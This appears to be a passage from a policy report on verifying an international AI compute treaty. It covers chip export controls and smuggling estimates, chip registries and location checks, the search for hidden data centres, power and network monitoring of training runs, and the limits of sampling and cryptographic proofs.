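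Panda and McKeon think the experience of verification is one of the more useful parts of the nuclear analogy, and that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. Domestic rules would also help a later treaty. IAEA inspectors check accounts that national law requires each plant to keep, but neither the United States nor China yet requires its data centres to keep comparable records of large training runs. Krawec, who compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI versions, similarly concluded that hardware inventories are a sound idea but have little chance in the short term, because no central authority can compel companies to report. Researchers could start building a public database of news, company announcements and shipping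 records now, because they wouldn't need anyone's permission.

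## Observed enforcement: chip export controls and the search for hidden data centres

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the closest existing test of whether governments can control computing power, and they have had large gaps. By one detailed estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies were legally renting additional computing power in data centres abroad. These gaps are weaker evidence about whether a treaty could be enforced than they seem, because China never agreed to the controls and no inspector had a right to count its chips.

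### What the controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, requires a licence to export chips above certain performance limits. The 2022 limits covered both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then designed two chips, the A800 and H800, for the Chinese market. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, they calculated about as fast as the restricted models but were legal because their connections were slower. BIS took a year to close this loophole. Allen testified to Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in that year. A treaty with a fixed technical limit would give manufacturers the same incentive to design chips just below it.

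American policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply. It relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what goes to American customers, and require buyers to screen remote users. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

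An export licence covers the sale of a chip but not what happens afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls provide no way to check who is using a chip, detect that it has been moved on through a third country, or stop a restricted company from renting the same computing power.

### Smuggled chips

The first widely used estimate of chip smuggling came from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases by modelling shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces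 found 132 listings for banned chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same speed. Epoch AI first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gave a median of 530,000. It then made a second estimate by multiplying the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

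That range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that comes to light is unknown. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, and allows anything from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its result is close to the 452,000 that an analyst at ChinaTalk calculated, but this doesn't strongly confirm it, because both estimates build on the CNAS model.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible globally, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI chips, but they make up roughly a third of China's. If all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents ran together at half of top speed, they would reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling in any of the detailed treaty proposals, in about 18 days. No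 one could do that because the chips are scattered among many owners, but 1% of them in one place would reach 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversion. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro with smuggling. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and denies smuggling any. The number of smaller prosecutions is growing. Fortune (2026) notes that companies' own compliance programmes have been the main safeguard.

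Trade records support the court cases. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. A sixfold gap is hard to explain by innocent differences, such as how each country records goods in transit. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade and company data to trace likely smuggling routes through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen.

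Chip smuggling has often been detected late. Epoch AI observes that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Exposing past deals helps prosecutors, but it would help a treaty much less, since a forbidden training run might have finished by then.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could still rent one in Malaysia. In guidance from May, BIS (2026) stated that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent needed a licence for the chips even outside China. But a data centre with non-Chinese owners could generally buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

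The US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The government then issued a new rule, which BIS (2026) said was meant to prevent companies from circumventing the controls through data centres in third countries.

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800,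 so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster of that size, running at half its top speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days and 10^25 in five months, which puts the threshold within the range of the treaty proposals. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

Operators that already serve such customers must get a licence by mid-February 2027, within 90 days, or face restrictions on future chips. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes two exemptions: one for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and one for companies with American headquarters, whose shipments require monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence rules.

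The United States can't send police into a Malaysian data centre, so enforcing the rule depends on the operator wanting more American chips later. The threat of being cut off is strong while the technology is improving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, the share of the world's computing power held by an operator cut off from new supplies would halve in about the same time. A treaty could use the same penalty as long as its members controlled the supply of chips.

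Chinese developers reportedly expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, thinks losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a similarly bleak outlook. These are forecasts about a rule only weeks old, and they also reflect a second cause. American companies have become better at stopping Chinese developers from training on the answers of American models, which one source partly blamed for Z.AI's possible delay. Still, companies would not expect a delay of six months or more from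 losing rented chips if they could easily replace them with smuggled and domestic ones.

### What changes when both sides consent

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures in response to the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Selling a banned American chip is not a crime in China, and sellers advertise openly. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would have agreed to declare its chips, punish people who hid them and admit inspectors. The same chip would be lawful in Shanghai if it were listed and kept in a declared data centre.

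The US record is also a poor guide to what serious enforcement could do, because enforcement has had little funding. CNAS calculated that smugglers' profits in three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. BIS's entire budget was $191 million, less than the value of some individual smuggling cases.

The smuggling figures therefore probably overstate how many chips would be smuggled under a treaty that both governments wanted to work, but they may understate how many a government could hide if it chose to cheat. Smugglers have to find customers, and Epoch AI could estimate their sales only because reporters had questioned so many of them. A secret state project would not need to advertise and could punish anyone who talked.

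### Tracking chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, mainly because a few factories make the chips and the data centres may be hard to find. A chip goes from TSMC to be packaged with memory, then to a server maker, and then to a data centre.

A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and the owner would have to report every sale or move. CNAS proposed part of this in 2025, asking BIS to require notice of each export, re-export and change of ownership. It thought BIS could do so under existing law. The November rule's monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five newly restricted countries are a small step in that direction, but they don't cover later sales of the chips.

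Spot checks can reveal whether chips listed in a registry are missing. As with cans of plutonium, a small random sample is enough if many are gone. Late in 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. If the other 50,000 really were gone, an inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% were gone, the inspector would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95% chance.

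Working out what a discrepancy means can take much longer. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, but didn't say how many were there. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have the servers. Nvidia was checking one of its own large customers, which is a reason to have someone else do the checking. A treaty would also need a deadline after which missing chips counted as a violation.

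Location verification would check roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, though a slow connection can make it look further away than it is. If the server were in Singapore, a reply that fast would show that the chip wasn't in mainland China.

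The method has two weaknesses. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against tampering before a treaty could rely on them. A chip that is switched off or disconnected also sends no reply. CNAS suggests that BIS require foreign owners to prove their chips' location periodically as a condition of importing more, so that a missing reply would raise suspicion. Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, but it is optional, so it will mostly track the chips of owners with nothing to hide. A Senate bill of that year, the Chip Security Act, proposed to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips.

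### Older chips and Chinese ones

A registry that began now would miss the millions of chips already in use, but their share of total computing power would fall quickly. If the combined computing power of new chips keeps doubling every nine months, the chips sold in the next 18 months will have three times the computing power of all those sold before. A registry of new chips would then cover about 75% of the total after 18 months and about 94% after three years.

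That is reassuring only if the danger depends on a country's share of the world's computing power. If a treaty sets a fixed ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, an old, unregistered chip can still contribute as many operations to a forbidden run as when it was new. Until those chips wear out, inspectors would have to find them through sales records, declarations and visits to data centres.

China's own chips are a bigger gap in any system that starts at TSMC. Until recently, they were of limited use for training. CNAS cites a count of 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known. Only two of these had been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei is the main designer, and SMIC, a Chinese company, makes many of its chips. Huawei also obtained some from TSMC, which the US then investigated over them. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal imports and domestic production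 together had given China about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

A treaty would therefore need inspectors at Chinese chip factories as well as at TSMC. Scher and Thiergart think export controls help verification by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate. But the controls also give China a reason to build its own complete supply chain, and foreign companies would have no records of what that chain produced.

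### Finding an undeclared data centre

Electricity use might reveal chips that are missing from the registry. If each chip draws 1,000 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and cooling add another 500 watts per chip, then 1,000 chips need 1.5 megawatts and 100,000 need 150 megawatts. The times in the table assume H100s running at half their top speed.

| Chips | Power | Comparable to | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
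|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | A large hospital | 117 days | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 120,000 American homes | 28 hours | 117 days |

A 150-megawatt site needs its own substation or power plant and extensive cooling equipment, both visible to satellites. A 1.5-megawatt site can fit inside an ordinary commercial building. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would therefore let inspectors concentrate on large sites, while a limit of 10^25 FLOP would require them to look for small sites too. Spreading training over many sites would make the distinction less clear.

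The Supermicro case shows how investigators can use power requirements as evidence. Grunewald notes that the servers that reportedly went to a company in Bangkok would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. The arithmetic above gives a similar figure, about 120 megawatts for the roughly 80,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate. A company that buys that many chips without the data centre capacity to run them has probably sent them elsewhere.

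Satellite surveys are good at measuring data centres that analysts already know about. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from the size and number of its cooling units and follow construction from month to month. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company announcements. But most owners of these sites advertise them, so the surveys can't show what share of hidden sites they miss.

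Judging by the smuggled chips, large amounts of computing power can go unnoticed among ordinary data centres when the host country isn't looking for it. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggling corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, which would draw about 700 megawatts if they all ran at once, nearly as much as San Diego. The evidence for them comes from court papers, sellers and journalists, not from images of the buildings that house them.

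Heat is another clue, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which infrared cameras can detect from a distance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power and heat monitoring as usable now for coarse detection. Neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and the survey found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms. If a country has 2,000 industrial sites with about the right power use and one of them is a secret data centre, a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 40 false leads. Inspectors could follow up that many if a treaty let them visit at short notice, but not if each visit required a diplomatic dispute.

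These methods cannot detect small training runs. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

Inspectors can use purchase records to narrow the search for hidden data centres. A large data centre needs transformers, backup generators, cooling equipment and fibre-optic cable, and relatively few companies supply the biggest items. Inspectors could compare orders for this equipment with declared sites, as UN inspectors did with orders for bacterial nutrients in Iraq.

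Employees may be the best source of information about violations. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of violation. CNAS recommends paying people who report smuggling, following the model of an American programme for financial fraud. That programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Senators introduced a bill for a similar scheme for smuggling in April 2025.

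How likely insiders are to report a secret data centre depends on the country. If 200 people know about one and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 18%. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of staff, yet it stayed largely hidden for years. A treaty could make reporting more likely by guaranteeing asylum and letting inspectors interview staff in private.

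### Compared with uranium and germs

A large AI site is easier to detect by its power use than a uranium enrichment plant. A modern centrifuge plant that could produce enough material for one bomb a year needs roughly 100 kilowatts, less than a tenth of what 1,000 AI chips need.

Once inspectors reach the right building, past uranium work is easier to detect than past computation, because uranium leaves traces for years and computations leave none on the chips. Whether inspectors can reconstruct those computations from records or instruments is a separate technical problem.

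A biological laboratory is harder to find than either. It needs little power, and its equipment is ordinary and made by many manufacturers. The smallest AI clusters are about as hard to notice, but they would need years to complete a forbidden training run, whereas a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria in weeks.

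## Technical studies: checking what chips compute without exposing secrets

An inspector who has found every chip in a data centre still can't tell whether its operator is breaking a compute treaty, because the operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, run permitted research and train a forbidden model within a single day.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors for the research institute RAND, breaks verification into parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the operator ran the work it declared and that this work followed the rules. They also have to confirm that the chips did nothing else, which is harder because an operator that cheated would leave the forbidden work out of its records. Researchers have proposed methods ranging from interviews to mathematical proofs, and in 2026 they tried some on real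 chips.

### Inspectors and interviews

Sending people to count chips and install cameras takes the least preparation. Of the eight detailed proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and only three include re-running declared work.

A rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing, so inspectors who relied on their own judgement would have to read code and internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could audit leading AI companies, recommends access to computing records, incident reports, internal risk assessments and meeting notes. It warns that this access could expose trade secrets and national security assets to theft or sabotage. The risk would be greater if a rival government had sent the auditors.

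Interviews with staff need no new technology either. The RAND paper lists whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of its six "layers" of verification, and describes them as the closest to ready. It says it is uncertain how well they would work against staff who are loyal or lie well.

If a treaty depended on inspectors recognising disguised training runs, hiring them could also be difficult, because the leading AI companies would be competing for the same people. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at those companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

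### What power use gives away

Training repeats one step many times. The chips pass data through the model, work backwards to calculate how each of the model's numbers should change, and then update those numbers. Running a finished model requires only the first operation, and the difference is visible in the electric current.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. A classifier built from these recordings could distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The chip's operator could falsify readings from the chip's own sensors, but not from a coil owned by an inspector.

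Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the program on each one without first teaching it that disguise. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The fourth updated only a small set of numbers added to the model and hid those brief updates among ordinary inference. The program caught it 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule that flags the dip in power during an update. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a forbidden run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, giving inspectors more time to find it.

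Inspectors can't anticipate every disguise, so the method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses recordings of permitted work alone and flags anything that doesn't resemble them. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of forbidden training, including training under five disguises. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

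The monitor's weak point is that its alarm level is set using recordings of permitted work, which have to come from the operator's own chips. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings was enough to hide one kind of concealed training completely. The monitor still raised no alarms during permitted work, so there was no sign of tampering. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. The experiment was also limited to a single chip and a tiny model of 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector.

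States may not accept a probe on every chip, but a meter on the site's main power supply is much simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how to detect large training runs from the whole site's power use. In these runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. In simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time.

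The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small training experiments, varying the work that much required roughly two to four times as much compute to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm would also be flagged.

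### Why a power meter can't count operations

Most proposed limits concern the amount of computation, which a power meter measures poorly. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on the numbers being processed. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation on Nvidia's A100 chip. An operator can therefore do its declared work with low-energy operations, let inspectors assume that work used more energy, and use the difference for hidden work.

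Suppose inspectors have confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit arithmetic. One operation then costs between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, while a hidden 8-bit operation can cost as little as 0.51. Let h be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. Two limits apply to the hidden work, measured as a multiple of that capacity:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

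time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 accounts for uncertainty about power used for cooling, idling and other overheads. The 2 is there because the chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect but leaves less time for it, and both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42. The meter then can't rule out hidden work amounting to 116% of the most the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic.

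That upper limit is a worst case, and it may not be achievable. In an actual attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The upper limit falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model. But inspectors don't yet have a reliable way to learn the clock speed, and without it, re-running the work hardly lowers the limit.

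How much these percentages matter depends on the treaty's compute limit. At full speed, 100,000 A100s could do about 10^27 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year. If the single-chip results applied to the whole cluster, which the study does not establish, hiding 41% of that would allow a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and hiding 5.9% would allow one of 6 × 10^25. Even under the most favourable conditions, power readings could rule out a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP but not one of 10^25.

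### Devices on network cables

A data centre is of little use unless its results can leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose monitoring every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world:

1. A device on the cable computes a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes but doesn't reveal what the data was.
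2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility.
4. Computers there repeat the work and check that it was permitted.

Neither side would trust a processor that the other had supplied, so in this design each side uses its own, and passive glass splitters send both processors the same light signal. The operator can therefore confirm that the inspectors' equipment sends out only hashes. The device also changes the timing of messages and replaces some of their technical fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, because an operator could otherwise use the timing and those fields to smuggle data out.

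This would show that the results of undeclared work had not left through the monitored cables. The work could still have happened, though, and someone could carry a trained model out on a disk unless guards searched people and equipment. Cankaya and colleagues specified the device but hadn't built it. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

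Another approach is to limit the network instead of inspecting its traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would not need to see any code, so the method would reveal little. How well it works depends on the limit set for training compute. Running at half their top speed, 128 H100s would take 250 years to reach 10^27 FLOP and two and a half years to reach 10^25, but only three months to reach 10^24.

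A more ambitious proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that simpler add-on devices, such as sealed power and network meters, can't verify what happens inside a computation.

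### Features built into chips

Circuits inside the chip could give the most exact record of what it computes. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations and data transfers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But these counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and operators can access them through the chip's own software, so their readings are weak evidence if an operator is determined to cheat.

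New chips could include stronger controls. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which lets the chip work only while its licence has operations left. Each circuit would need at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would use about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Many recent chips already offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run software they have both approved on data neither can see. Inspectors could use it to check a secret model and learn only the result, but the UN board doubts that today's versions would withstand every state-level attack.

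Who made a chip is a bigger problem than how many transistors it has. China would have to trust data from a chip designed in California, and the United States would have to trust data from a Huawei chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single test could give enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who could alter a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that treaty hardware doesn't need to make tampering impossible, only evident, as IAEA seals do. That standard is sensible only if the time between inspections is shorter than a forbidden training run.

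### Re-running a random sample

If an operator says it spent an hour training a permitted model, inspectors can take the model's state at the start, repeat the hour's work and see whether they get the same result. To do this, they need the model, the data and the code, which are some of the operator's most valuable secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, therefore proposes doing this check in a data centre that both sides have inspected and both guard, and that would release only a verdict. Scher and Thiergart call for the same thing but describe it as "a tall order".

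Inspectors don't have to repeat everything. If a share f of the work is undeclared and they check n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one undeclared piece is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of work undeclared (f) | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The formula doesn't include the data centre's size, but a cheat needs a smaller share of a larger data centre. In a year, 100,000 H100s running at half their top speed perform about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP. A forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP would take up 32% of that, so eight checks would give a 95% chance of catching it. For the same chance, a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take up 0.32%, would require about 930 checks, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would require about 9,300.

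If each piece is one minute of the whole cluster's work and the trusted data centre has 1,000 chips of the same kind, each check would take at least 100 minutes. The 930 checks would take about 65 days, which is practical. The 9,300 checks would take 21 months, so the treaty that requires them would need a bigger trusted data centre.

These figures assume that inspectors can sample from all the work the chips do, including work the operator wants to hide, and that a check always exposes undeclared work. If a check works only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many checks. If they sample from a list the operator wrote, they can't find a forbidden run that the operator left off it, however many checks they do. They must therefore sample from a record the operator can't edit, such as hashes of the network traffic, and use power readings or chip counters to look for hours of computing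 missing from that record.

Repeating a computation exactly is also harder than it sounds, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If inspectors allow for small differences, a cheat may be able to hide something within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that inspectors could reproduce inference on Nvidia hardware down to the last bit without slowing the operator's system, provided that the software avoids one type of operation and the operator records details such as how many requests the chip handled together. The inspectors would need either identical chips, specially designed ones, or software that imitates every rounding step.

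Training has had less attention. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides training into blocks, re-runs some of them in a protected part of a computer, and compares the results with hashes the operator recorded. The comparison still has to tolerate small numerical differences. The system lets customers check a company that trains models for them, and such a company is a much weaker adversary than a government hiding a strategic project.

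### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could in principle remove the need for a trusted data centre. The operator would publish a mathematical proof that a particular computation produced a particular result, and anyone could check it. If the proof is "zero knowledge", the checker learns nothing about the hidden data except that the claim is true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends this idea to claims that require outside judgement, such as a doctor's assessment of confidential records.

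The main obstacle has been the extra computation needed to prove every step of a large model's work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces that computation by checking only selected paths through the model. Its proofs are much faster to produce than those of a leading earlier system, but they reveal some of the model's internal values and possibly some of its parameters. The researchers plan to hide these values with a zero-knowledge proof covering only the selected paths.

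*FlashProve-Next* (2026) tries to list in advance exactly what a check discloses. The list includes what commercial AI services already reveal to customers, such as the length of an answer and how long it took, and a few public facts, such as when the company updated its model. The check is not supposed to reveal the total number of requests or how the company divides them among its machines. Treaty negotiators could start from a list like this, because each side could see what it was agreeing to reveal.

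Physical monitoring has no comparable list. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and parameters, but they measured only how well their own probe detected training, not what else it revealed. Their program worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 readings, which suggests that inspectors could record much less detail. That would probably expose fewer secrets, though someone would have to test this by trying to extract them.

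Proofs also cannot detect undeclared work. An operator could prove that 1,000 chips ran a permitted model while another 1,000 trained a forbidden one. Inspectors would still need a way to account for every chip.

### How ready the methods are

Four reports have assessed the whole range of methods, and their timetables differ.

| Report | Available soonest | Needs development | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
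| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Chip features, network taps, physical sensors | No date; depends on solving listed research problems |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections and cameras | Most technical methods | Years for most; under two to design and test one sealed add-on device |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Agreements to pool resources | Rules on what data centres compute | About five years of serious effort |
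| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring | Operation counters in chips, proofs of training | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |

Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to start very soon, but the Oxford report concludes that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They differ largely because they assume different levels of access. Scher and Thiergart expect governments that badly want a treaty to let inspectors in, and rely on that access to make up for missing technology. The Oxford team assumes that a treaty may have to cover military and intelligence computing without exposing it, and that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If governments are that secretive, the Oxford estimate is safer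 to rely on.

Functions that manufacturers would have to build into new chips have the longest timetable, five and a half to eight years in total. Add-on devices would avoid the wait for old chips to wear out, but experts also disagree about how close they are to being ready. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a sealed add-on would take two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such designs among those without working prototypes. The UN board found that experts' views ranged even more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

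The RAND paper is more optimistic about the eventual result. It argues that a complete version of any one of its six layers could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that controls a site's staff, power supply and building plans could weaken several at once.

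Power monitoring has advanced since these reports appeared. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no one had systematically tested whether programs could recognise training that an operator was trying to disguise. The experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp have begun to test this, though only on single chips. The next useful test would be on a large cluster, with one team trying to hide a training run and another trying to find it.

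If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, they can require the operator to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback that makes known data centres controllable even if every other method fails. An operator, they reason, can cut power to a whole site from one place, and inspectors can easily confirm that it stays off. For known sites, a full halt is therefore easier to verify than a cap on the size of training runs, but it costs more.

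### Inspections that no government has to request

When monitoring produces a warning, someone has to decide whether it justifies an inspection. Governments have the right to demand challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, but they have never used it. In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at the Alva Myrdal Centre proposed that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically. They argue that governments are especially reluctant to accuse a country backed by a great power.

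The proposed system has three parts. A permanent monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any measurements that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when a member asked or the data looked wrong. Certain anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection even if no government had made an accusation. The monitoring network has some precedent. In the treaties studied, international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

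Whether this worked would depend on the false-alarm rate. Kimpson's monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so an alarm from one chip could not justify an inspection. A better rule might require alarms from thousands of chips at once, since a large training run would affect them together. However, a routine software update could do the same.

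A meter on the whole site would be easier to use as a trigger. In the simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, the false-alarm rate over a full day was 0.1%. At that rate, a treaty covering 500 large data centres would produce a false alarm about every two days, or roughly 180 a year. The OPCW used to inspect more industrial sites than that each year, so an agency of similar size could handle that many alarms if real data centres behave like the simulated ones.

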